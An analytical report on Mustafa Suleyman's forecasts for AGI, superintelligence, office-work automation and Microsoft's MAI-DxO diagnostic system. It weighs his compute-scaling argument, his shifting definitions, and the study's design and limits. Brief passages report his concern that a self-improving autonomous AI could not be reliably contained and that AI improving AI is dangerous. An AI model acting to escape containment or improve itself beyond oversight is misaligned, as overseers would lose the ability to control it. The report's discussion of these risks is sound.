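# Mustafa Suleyman's forecasts as head of Microsoft AI: AGI, medical superintelligence and white-collar work

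## Suleyman's position at Microsoft and the reasoning behind his forecasts

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology entrepreneur who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI and has run Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, since March 2024. In that role he has repeatedly forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a "medical superintelligence" that diagnoses far better than expert doctors. In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he forecast that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He bases all these forecasts on the same argument about computing power, and Microsoft stands to gain if its customers believe them.

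### From Copilot to frontier models

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hired Suleyman to run consumer products. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), Nadella gave him the teams behind the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and told staff that Microsoft would keep building products on OpenAI's models. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft's contract barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself, and OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived.

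A new contract changed this on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners, holds about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft announced a 2026 amendment that made this licence non-exclusive. Nine days after the October contract, Suleyman (2025) announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that he would lead a team to build Microsoft's most advanced models. In March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft AI vice president, would take over Copilot so that Suleyman could spend all his energy on models. His team released seven models that June. By December he was saying that Microsoft was two or three months behind the most capable models in existence and that the gap was deliberate,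 as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*.

Microsoft sells AI to the employers whose office work Suleyman expects AI to automate, and it is moving into the hospitals where he expects AI to diagnose patients. He has said that 493 of the 500 largest companies keep and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to train a new health model on the clinic's patient records and deploy it in its hospitals. Microsoft also increasingly charges by use, so its income rises as customers hand over more work. Nadella told investors in October that customers spend more as agents, AI systems that carry out work in many steps, "take on higher-value work" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The division that Microsoft now calls "Agents and Infra" brought in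 $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion revenue in the quarter to September 2026, though the division's revenue includes ordinary cloud computing and office software as well as AI (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*).

The forecasts also help Suleyman justify his budget at Microsoft. Asked why the company should pay to train its own frontier models when it can license OpenAI's, he answered that superintelligence is "just around the corner" and will be the most valuable technology of all time, so Microsoft cannot depend on another firm for it. A later arrival date would weaken that case. He may still be right, and someone who plans large training runs knows things that outsiders do not. But his stake in the forecasts is a good reason to judge them on the argument he gives and to put little weight on his standing.

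### What he means by the terms

Suleyman gave the argument at length in a June 2026 interview, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, with Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's Decoder podcast. At the end, Patel asked him for precise definitions. Suleyman defined AGI as AI that is "as good as most people at most things". He said a superintelligence dramatically exceeds human performance across many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself, such as new molecules or materials. He described the singularity as a much later stage, decades away, when a superintelligence improves itself without limit.

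The bar for AGI here is fairly low, because AI has to match an ordinary person rather than an expert, and "most things" allows for exceptions that he did not list. Seven months earlier, in his essay on humanist superintelligence, Suleyman had written that AGI is commonly seen as the point at which AI matches humans at *all* tasks. In that essay he also treated continuous self-improvement as a likely property of superintelligence, but by June 2026 he was using unlimited self-improvement to define the singularity. Anyone comparing his forecast dates across the years therefore has to check which definition he was using for each.

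The distinction between tasks and jobs matters for Suleyman's forecasts about work. In labour economics, a task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract or preparing a set of slides, and a job is the whole role made up of such tasks. Suppose a lawyer's week consists of 20 kinds of task and AI learns to do 12 of them. AI can then do most of the tasks, but the firm may still need the lawyer for the other eight. The number of tasks AI can do does not determine whether the firm will employ fewer lawyers or give the same ones more clients.

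Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, while adoption is how far organisations use it for real work. Microsoft's own experience shows that adoption does not follow automatically from capability. The company had been selling Copilot for years when it merged the consumer and business teams in March 2026, partly to "drive better adoption", according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). A forecast that AI *will have automated* most office tasks by a certain date, and not just that it *will be able* to do them, depends on adoption as well as capability. Adoption in turn depends on budgets, liability and habit, and the history of computing power is little guide to these.

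### The argument from computing power

Suleyman's reasoning starts from the past growth of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. He told Decoder that training compute had grown by 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold, in 15 years. That is an average increase of about 6.3-fold a year, or a doubling every four and a half months.

The next step links compute to performance. Suleyman describes progress as "log-linear", which means that each *multiplication* of compute by ten *adds* roughly the same amount to a model's score on a test. The following figures are invented, but they show the pattern:

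| Training compute (units) | Test score | Extra units needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – |
| 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 900 |

These scores form a straight line on a chart with compute in powers of ten along the bottom. As the last column shows, every ten points takes ten times as much compute as the ten before, so progress looks steady only as long as compute keeps multiplying. If developers added the same number of chips each year, the gains would shrink year by year. The line must also flatten eventually, since no score can pass 100.

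Suleyman then argues that compute will keep multiplying. In a post on X, he predicted another thousand-fold growth in "effective compute" by the end of 2028, and in December 2026 he said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". In the invented example, a thousand-fold increase adds 30 points.

These statements do not all measure the same thing. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware, so if researchers find a way to reach the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The trillion-fold figure in the same post refers to training compute alone, yet he multiplies the two together. The difference affects how safe the forecast is, because a company can secure hardware growth by ordering chips and data centres years ahead but cannot order a research result. The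 pace he described to Decoder, three orders of magnitude in three years, or tenfold a year, is also faster than the historical one. At the average rate of the past 15 years, the same growth would take three years and nine months. That gap is small, and better methods could well close it, but a forecast with a deadline of 12 or 18 months has little room for delay.

Suleyman told Patel that the next few orders of magnitude of compute will probably bring AI level with people on many more tasks, as had happened with coding in the previous six months. As evidence, he says that essentially the same general-purpose architecture has worked for sound, images, text and code. That is true only if "architecture" means neural networks in general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so part of the gain over those 15 years came from better designs as well as more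 compute. Still, one family of methods has succeeded in one field after another, which is real evidence that it will succeed in more.

The trend is weaker evidence about when AI will reach a given level. Using a log-linear trend to estimate when AI will match accountants requires AI's current score on accounting work, a competent accountant's score, and the number of points each tenfold increase adds. Suleyman gave none of these in the interview for any profession. The date depends heavily on the slope. If a tenfold increase adds ten points in coding but only two in legal drafting, a thousandfold increase adds 30 points in coding and six in legal drafting.

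At the December event that Lichtenberg covered, Suleyman said that people who worked on AI between 2010 and 2020 had lived in "the flat part of the exponential", when repeated tenfold gains had hardly any effect on the outside world. Later gains changed a great deal. This pattern is plausible if a system becomes useful only once it passes some threshold of reliability. But in that case, steady progress on tests can continue for a decade before it affects offices, or it can transform them suddenly, and the straight trend line does not show where the threshold lies.

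Suleyman argues that scaling compute will bring AI to human-level performance on most tasks, but he regards it as an open question whether language models are enough to go further. He told Patel that "a couple more big breakthroughs" are probably necessary on the way to superintelligence. Self-sustaining progress would require models that discover new knowledge and help to improve their successors.

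### Work that a computer cannot check

The step from coding to other professions is the weakest in the argument, and Patel, who has a background in law, raised it immediately. A computer can run code and report at once whether it works, but there is no such check for a legal brief. A judge decides, and Patel pointed out that the judge can send you to jail if the brief is wrong.

The objection has force because of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Code can be graded automatically by a program that runs each answer against a set of tests, and this can be done millions of times at low cost. Suleyman described Microsoft's collection of such training environments as a way to improve systematically "against any objective that we choose".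 But somebody must be able to score the objective. If a senior lawyer must read every attempt, training becomes slow and expensive, and two senior lawyers may disagree about the grade.

Suleyman answered that code is less clear-cut than it looks. A program can run well and still be hard to extend, or not be the app the customer wanted. Judging this takes taste and commercial sense, some of which models have already had to learn. But he conceded that the training signal in coding comes mainly from what a machine can verify.

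He also cited chatbots, which in his view have reached roughly human level through feedback from real use, even though no automatic test can measure whether a conversation went well. When Patel asked how he measured their performance, Suleyman pointed to the very large number of people who turn to chatbots for advice, coaching and emotional support. He also mentioned his own assistant's daily briefing, which he rated above what his chief of staff can produce. Patel replied that summarising email and helping a person through a crisis are different abilities, even in people. Suleyman conceded that one could "quibble" about whether this was technically human-level performance.

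The success of chatbots refutes the strongest form of the objection, that AI can improve only where a machine can mark the answers. Human reactions can evidently serve as a training signal too, and developers could in principle collect them from lawyers and accountants.

Legal work may not improve as fast as coding did, and the forecasts depend on that speed. The signal is also not as good. A person who asks a chatbot for a restaurant or for comments on an essay can usually tell soon afterwards whether the answer helped. A client who receives a well-written contract may be happy with it for three years, until a dispute reveals that the liability clause does not hold. Training on the client's satisfaction would have rewarded the bad clause. In much professional work, customers pay an expert because they cannot judge the result themselves, so they may approve of work that is wrong. The number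 of users is limited as evidence in the same way, since it shows that people find chatbots useful but not how the advice compares with a professional's.

The point about code has a similar gap. Good code does require judgement, but models may have improved mostly on the part that tests can verify, while their judgement lagged behind. Ruling this out would require measuring the two separately, and Suleyman offered no such measurement.

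Patel's objection also has limits, because professions mix tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not. Software can confirm that a case cited in a brief exists, that a contract uses its defined terms consistently, or that a set of accounts balances, but it can't so easily confirm that a lawyer should settle or that a marketing campaign suits the brand. Within each job, AI is therefore likely to advance fastest on the tasks with a clear right answer. The same applies to medicine. A published case with a confirmed diagnosis has a known answer to check against, much like a coding problem, while the choice of treatment for a frail patient with three illnesses often has none.

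## When AGI, capable agents and superintelligence would arrive

### Two to five generations of chips

In December 2024, nine months after he joined Microsoft, Suleyman said AGI could not be achieved on the GB200, Nvidia's latest AI chip at the time, but would be plausible "in the next two to five generations". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recently told Reddit users that AGI was possible on current hardware. In *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*, Patel asked Suleyman whether he agreed, specifying that "current" meant within one or two generations of the chips then available.

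He put each generation at 18 to 24 months. Counting from the interview, that gives these dates:

| Generations needed | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Two | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Five | June 2032 | December 2034 |

The full range is three to ten years. In the same answer he also said "within the next five to seven years", meaning December 2029 to December 2031, which is in the middle of the table and is probably his best guess. He declined to call two years a high probability. When Patel summed up the answer as two to ten years, Suleyman replied that the uncertainty was too great for "any categorical declarations". "Plausible" is also a weak word. Chips can be powerful enough for AGI years before anyone works out how to build it with them.

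Suleyman was cautious because he expected chip performance and performance per dollar to improve less smoothly than before. He also counted physical labour as part of what an AGI must handle, and said much of his scepticism came from the difficulty of robotics.

The press presented Suleyman's answer as a dispute with Altman. The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes* framed it that way, and so did Windows Central, whose headline put AGI within seven years and left out the ten-year end of Suleyman's range. The two did disagree, but by less than the coverage suggested. Patel had taken "current hardware" to include hardware as many as two generations ahead, and Suleyman's range begins at two generations. Suleyman had also said that progress was accelerating very fast and that he agreed with "that sentiment". Fortune (2025) reported that a year later he was calling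 Altman "courageous".

Patel noted reports that OpenAI could end its Microsoft contract once it declared AGI, which gave Altman a financial incentive to say AGI was close. By the same logic, Suleyman, as Microsoft's head of AI, had an incentive to say it was far off.

### Agents that shop and agents that make money

In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Copilot Actions, a Microsoft tool that types and clicks in a web browser on the user's behalf, was still in development and sometimes bought the wrong thing. He was sure it would work within six or 12 months (June or December 2026), or 18 months in the worst case (June 2027). The interviewer asked whether an autonomous agent could be buying the Christmas presents by December 2026. "I'm pretty certain that you will be," he said, and called it "highly likely".

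A few days later, Suleyman explained on the technology podcast Moonshots (2025) why he expected agents. AI had first learned to recognise things, such as the contents of a photograph, and then to generate text and images. He argued that once a model generates the right output at every step, its outputs become a sequence of actions that resembles the work of a project manager or a start-up founder.

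The weak point is "every step", because errors compound. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of its tasks (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful, which is a decent reason to expect sudden progress. But it also makes the date very sensitive to error rates, which Suleyman did not give. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. Copilot Actions relied partly on the user to catch them, asking permission before each new action, which limited its autonomy.

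Suleyman's shopping forecast falls due in December 2026. The interviewer had asked whether an agent *could* be doing the buying by then, which would require only a working product. Suleyman answered that it *would* be, a stronger claim because the shopper must also trust the agent with the money. His broader forecast, that agents would "work", runs until June 2027. He gave no success rate for it, so people will be able to argue that it came true or that it didn't.

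Some years earlier, he had proposed a much harder test, which he calls the modern Turing test. The original Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In Suleyman's version, an agent receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. He told Moonshots that agents "don't really work yet" but that the necessary abilities would come into view "in the next couple of years". One of the hosts took this to mean that agents would start to pass the test in 2027. Suleyman did not correct him, but he did not name the year himself, so it should not be treated as his forecast.

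Passing once would prove little. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten, so if 100 agents each put their $100,000 on such a bet, about ten would pass with no business sense. The test is informative only if the same system passes repeatedly or someone examines how it made the money.

The hosts also asked whether solving science and engineering would be easier or harder for AI than passing this test. Suleyman said it would be harder, because companies already have records of office work that models can learn from, and a person can guide an agent through a business problem but not through unknown territory. For mathematics, this ranking now looks doubtful. In November 2026, AI produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)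 includes the proof in a run of results. A computer can check a proof, as it can check code, but not a business plan. Suleyman had refused to date breakthroughs in mathematics, though, and said it would be "very odd to bet against them".

### Superintelligence soon, the singularity much later

Suleyman also declined to say on Moonshots when superintelligence would arrive. When pressed for an earliest and a latest year, he said he did not know. He later explained that he had dodged the question on purpose, because safety work was urgent whether superintelligence was one, ten or twenty years away.

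Six months later he told Decoder that superintelligence was "just around the corner", but in the same interview he said that human-level performance on most tasks is "still very far from superintelligence". A superintelligence, he said, would have to enter a completely unfamiliar field and learn it from scratch. He described today's agents as still specialised in areas such as chat or coding, and said nobody has fully tested whether they can learn a new field in this way. He also conceded that a couple more breakthroughs are probably needed and that language models may not be enough.

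He denied that these gaps would slow progress over the next few years. He thought existing methods would go "a very long way" in three years, and that language models might improve a great deal by using existing databases and software tools. This is a reasonable argument for continued progress but a poor one for superintelligence being close, because nobody can say when a missing breakthrough will come. His team was experimenting with one candidate for such a breakthrough, a variant of the standard design called the looped transformer, but he said no lab seemed to have got it into production.

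Suleyman said the singularity was "decades away" and would not "knock on the door in the next five years". Patel had asked about it because of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and now runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity" and did not have long to prepare for AGI, as kamal reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AGI Is Coming Fast* (2026). Hassabis had earlier expected AGI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, which was not far from Suleyman's own AGI forecast.

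In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported a growing belief among the people building frontier AI that the singularity had already begun, which went further than Hassabis had. Suleyman sounds cautious by comparison, but much of the difference comes from his definition of the singularity, which requires improvement without limit. Someone who uses the word to mean a period of very rapid change can say it is happening in 2026 without contradicting him. Like Suleyman, the AI critic Gary Marcus expects no singularity this decade, but in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he disagrees with Suleyman about superintelligence, which he thinks will most likely not come this decade either.

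The proof of the Riemann hypothesis since June has favoured Suleyman on one part of his definition of superintelligence, the discovery of new knowledge. But he had specified that a superintelligence discovers things *by itself*, and VentureBeat noted that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. On 25 November, Suleyman wrote on X that the industry was "crossing a threshold" and had to put safety and alignment research first, according to IT之家's *微软AI负责人警告：我们正跨越危险门槛* (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*, linked the warning to the proof.

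His view of self-improving AI seems to have changed as well. In December 2025 he saw no sign that AI systems were improving themselves, and he told Bloomberg that the ability to rewrite their own code or set their own goals would begin to emerge within five years, "maybe 10". By August 2026 Discovery Loop, a company with backing from Google, was planning to use its automated research system to improve its own AI designs, Axios reported. In November Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability and said the prospect made him "really, really nervous" (Abhijith M B, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). He seems to have given no new date, but his earlier estimate of five to ten years now looks too long.

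### A nearer date or a lower bar

Between 2024 and 2026 Suleyman's forecasts came to sound much more imminent. Over the same period he also changed what two of the three terms mean:

| Term | Earlier definition | June 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Performs well in *all* human-level environments, physical labour included (December 2024) | As good as most people at most things |
| Superintelligence | Better than all humans combined at *all* tasks, and able to keep improving itself (December 2025) | At least level with people at all tasks, far better at *many* of them, and able to discover new knowledge by itself |
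| Singularity | Improves itself exponentially, far beyond human intelligence (December 2024) | Improves itself without limit |

Suleyman's definition of superintelligence became much less demanding in six months. The June definition could include a system that greatly outperformed people in mathematics, coding and chemistry but ran a hotel no better than an ordinary manager. That system would clearly fail the earlier definition. His view of the technology may therefore have changed very little between December, when he had no idea when superintelligence would arrive, and June, when he saw it around the corner. He told Moonshots that AGI and superintelligence are "just points on a curve", and if so, the dates depend on which points he chooses. His definition of the singularity hardly changed, and he still expected it to be decades away.

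The change in Suleyman's definition of AGI is harder to judge, because "most things" could still include physical work. He did not mention robots when he gave the June definition. If he still counts jobs such as plumbing and nursing, the requirement has loosened only from all environments to most. If he now means only work at a computer, he has dropped the physical work that made him sceptical in 2024. He has not publicly replaced his 2024 dates, but in June he called AGI the first rung of a ladder and superintelligence the second. If he expects superintelligence soon, he must expect AGI even sooner, near the early end of his 2024 range or before it.

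Suleyman's timeline for office work got shorter, and comparing his forecasts for it largely avoids the problem of definitions. In the 2024 interview he also said that AI could likely perform most human knowledge work in five to ten years, between December 2029 and December 2034. In December 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he expected models to beat people at many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks in 2027 or 2028. "Many, if not most" is looser than "most", but that difference can hardly explain a shift of one to seven years.

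On Moonshots, Suleyman admitted that he had "totally" failed to foresee how cheap AI would become, and he estimated that the cost of running a model had fallen a hundredfold in two years. This unexpected fall in costs would by itself have justified shortening his timeline somewhat, but his incentives had also reversed. In 2024, an early AGI threatened Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. By June 2026, a new contract had secured Microsoft's rights until 2032, and Suleyman had a frontier laboratory to fund. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor influenced him.

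### Microsoft's own frontier models

Suleyman has also forecast the progress of his own team, which he knows better than outsiders do and partly controls. In 2024 he told Patel that only three or four laboratories would be able to afford to train the next size of frontier model, and that Microsoft would leave this to OpenAI. Microsoft had little choice, because its contract with OpenAI at the time capped the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) explained in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. In November 2025, with the cap gone, he estimated that it would be "a good year or two" before his team produced frontier models, which means between November 2026 and November 2027.

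Microsoft has progressed quickly since then. In June 2026 the team released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Suleyman said roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks, though Microsoft had not yet deployed it at scale. In October he told staff that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained with a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. A base model is what the first stage of training produces, before developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using tests of how well a model understands and predicts patterns in data. A lead on these tests is a good sign for the finished model, but its quality also depends on the later training.

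By December, 13 months after the estimate, Suleyman said Microsoft was two or three months behind the absolute frontier. He was right, and at the early end of his range, if "frontier models" means models in the same class as the best. His team had not yet built the best model in the world, but if the term means that, it still had until November 2027.

Suleyman's claim that the gap is deliberate deserves some suspicion. His reason was that being at the absolute frontier costs a great deal, which is surely true. But in June he had described the gap as something his team still had to close. He said it would "take time for us to truly get to the absolute frontier" and that building a great laboratory would probably take another two or three years. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is choosing to stay three months behind or is unable to catch up. The claim also makes his forecast safe, because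 he can now attribute any remaining gap to policy.

Nadella has been playing down the race for the most capable model. In a December 2026 essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, he argued that most companies do not need the smartest model and should care about useful outcomes. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found this persuasive but also convenient for the company that sells Copilot. The argument also suits a laboratory that is slightly behind. It does not contradict Suleyman's dates, but if Nadella is right, the arrival of superintelligence will matter less to most of Microsoft's customers than Suleyman's case for building it implies.

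## Medical superintelligence within two to three years

According to Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start*, Suleyman said on 6 November 2025 that Microsoft had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years", or between November 2027 and November 2028. He added that the work, which builds on AI that reasons through problems, would still require breakthroughs. A "line of sight" is also less than a promise. In his essay of the same day, Suleyman said more firmly that medical superintelligence would arrive, but gave a vaguer date of "in the next few years".

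In the essay, Suleyman describes "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and very capable planning and prediction in working hospitals. He also promises world-class treatment everywhere. Expert-level performance is a lower standard than his general definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to far exceed human performance. The breadth would still be superhuman, because no doctor is an expert in cancer, heart disease and infections at once.

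Suleyman presents such a system as a safer kind of superintelligence. He doubts that anyone could control an autonomous machine that keeps improving itself, because its developers would have to contain it again after every change. He told Reuters that specialist models with limited autonomy can be superhuman in their field and pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". One of his examples was AI that develops molecules, which Reuters took as a reference to AlphaFold, DeepMind's family of models that predict protein structures.

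The comparison with AlphaFold does not fit Microsoft's own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, well. AlphaFold can do little besides predict molecular structures, while MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for general-purpose language models, which can still write code or draft contracts even if they are used only for medicine. If the system is safe, it is more because a doctor decides whether to act on its advice than because its abilities are narrow.

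### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Suleyman's main evidence was an experiment that King and Nori (2025) had announced that June in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), including Suleyman, give the full account in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes difficult cases for teaching, and turned each into an interactive exercise.

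The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case began with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils had persisted despite antibiotics. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the diagnostician specifically asks for it. If the diagnostician orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible invented result, because "not available" would reveal that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model, the "judge", compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning any remaining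 error would hardly change the treatment. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and tests cost roughly what a large American health system charges.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases.
- The second picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between them.
- The third argues against the current favourite.
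- The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- The fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

After a debate, the panel decides whether to ask, test or commit.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without MAI-DxO, focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered in the first round that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any test, and the gatekeeper said the patient had drunk some. A test for toxic alcohols then confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795. However, the gatekeeper answers truthfully from the file, while a real patient in withdrawal might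 deny drinking sanitiser or be too confused to say.

字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, describes a similar case from a later version of the study, in which a patient kept falling and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disorders. With MAI-DxO it connected the gums to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. The researchers picked both cases as illustrations, so the averages are better evidence:

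| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, though it cut the cost by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

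Suleyman's essay overstated MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors. He wrote that it reached 85% while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. But 20% was the physicians' average, and the best of them scored 41%. The version that reached 85.5% also cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did. The budget version scored below 85.5% but still beat the physicians on both accuracy and cost.

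### From journal cases to ordinary patients

The models' training data might have included the cases, so Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest until they had finished designing the system. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did just as well on them. The physicians worked only on these 56 cases, while the table's AI scores cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on the newer cases, so this difference does not explain the gap between their scores and the physicians'.

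The physicians' working conditions explain some of the gap with MAI-DxO. They were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and worked alone without online sources for about 12 minutes per case. The researchers banned online searches because the answers are published online. In a later Microsoft test, physicians scored 22% without reference works and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). These normal aids therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap.

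Neither comparison included specialists. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported TechCrunch's objection that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2025 and asked whether it is fairer to compare such a system with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026).

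King's reply is partly persuasive. For patients who would wait months for a specialist, the realistic alternative is a generalist, so outperforming generalists matters. But that supports a claim about access to care, whereas "superintelligence" means surpassing the best doctors. The places with the fewest specialists may also lack the scanners and laboratories that MAI-DxO relies on.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for the forecast. The Stack followed its headline, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, with the question "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", a reference to the medical saying that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses (common illnesses) before zebras (rare ones). The 304 cases include no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease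 that is not there.

This matters a lot in ordinary practice. Suppose one in 1,000 tired patients has a certain rare disease. A system could score 100% on the journal cases and still wrongly suspect the disease in 2% of the patients who don't have it. Even if it detected every true case, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each one, and each alarm could lead to scans or a biopsy.

Microsoft has partly answered this objection with a second set of cases, drawn from the records of emergency patients. On these more typical cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, EconoTimes reported. The system's lead shrank from 47 points to 33 but was still large. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that MAI-DxO's benefits were limited in emergencies, so the underlying models probably account for much of the result here too. The patients were apparently ill enough to be admitted, so the second set does not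 settle the question of false alarms.

Other research suggests that the models' diagnostic ability is real. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in which OpenAI's o1, an older model than o3, consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. The summary recommends using such models only as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Doctors need that list early, when they have to decide what to rule out first. MAI-DxO keeps such a list, but its accuracy score counts only the final answer.

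None of these results shows that patients would do better. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time, a treatment exists, and the tests do less harm than the disease. MAI-DxO's cost figures leave out pain, risk and waiting. Suleyman's definition also includes planning and treatment, which the experiment did not test.

### A planned trial and a model for the Mayo Clinic

The peer-reviewed journal *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), almost 16 months after the first announcement. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (*SDBench*) have released the code so that other researchers can test their own systems, but those researchers need a licence for the journal cases and accreditation for the hospital records.

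The headline score was 83%, slightly below the 85.5% reported in 2025, even though the best results now came from OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 85.5% came from combining several panels, and the two scores may not reflect the same set-up, so the difference doesn't show that progress has stopped. But a score above 80% leaves little room for improvement, and further gains on these cases would be weak evidence that the forecast is on track. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement in the study came from stronger underlying models. That fits Suleyman's argument from computing power, though the models were OpenAI's.

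Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. 박 wrote in October that the study was under way, but EconoTimes called it planned and noted that Microsoft had given no start date. If the researchers treat the physicians' opinion as the right answer, they will mark the system wrong whenever it detects something the physicians missed. To show that the system is better than the physicians, the researchers would have to follow patients until the true diagnosis became clear.

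In June 2026, Microsoft agreed to build a separate health model with the Mayo Clinic. The clinic is contributing anonymised records and what it calls longitudinal insights, meaning information that follows patients over time. These data could fill two gaps in the journal cases, because they include routine patients and record what happened after treatment. But they come from one unusually well-equipped hospital group, so a model that learns from them may do less well elsewhere.

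Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinics, according to HLTH's *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic Partner to Develop Frontier AI Model for Healthcare* (2026). Microsoft AI writes in *Our values in operation* that the model should improve Copilot Health, Microsoft's consumer health assistant.

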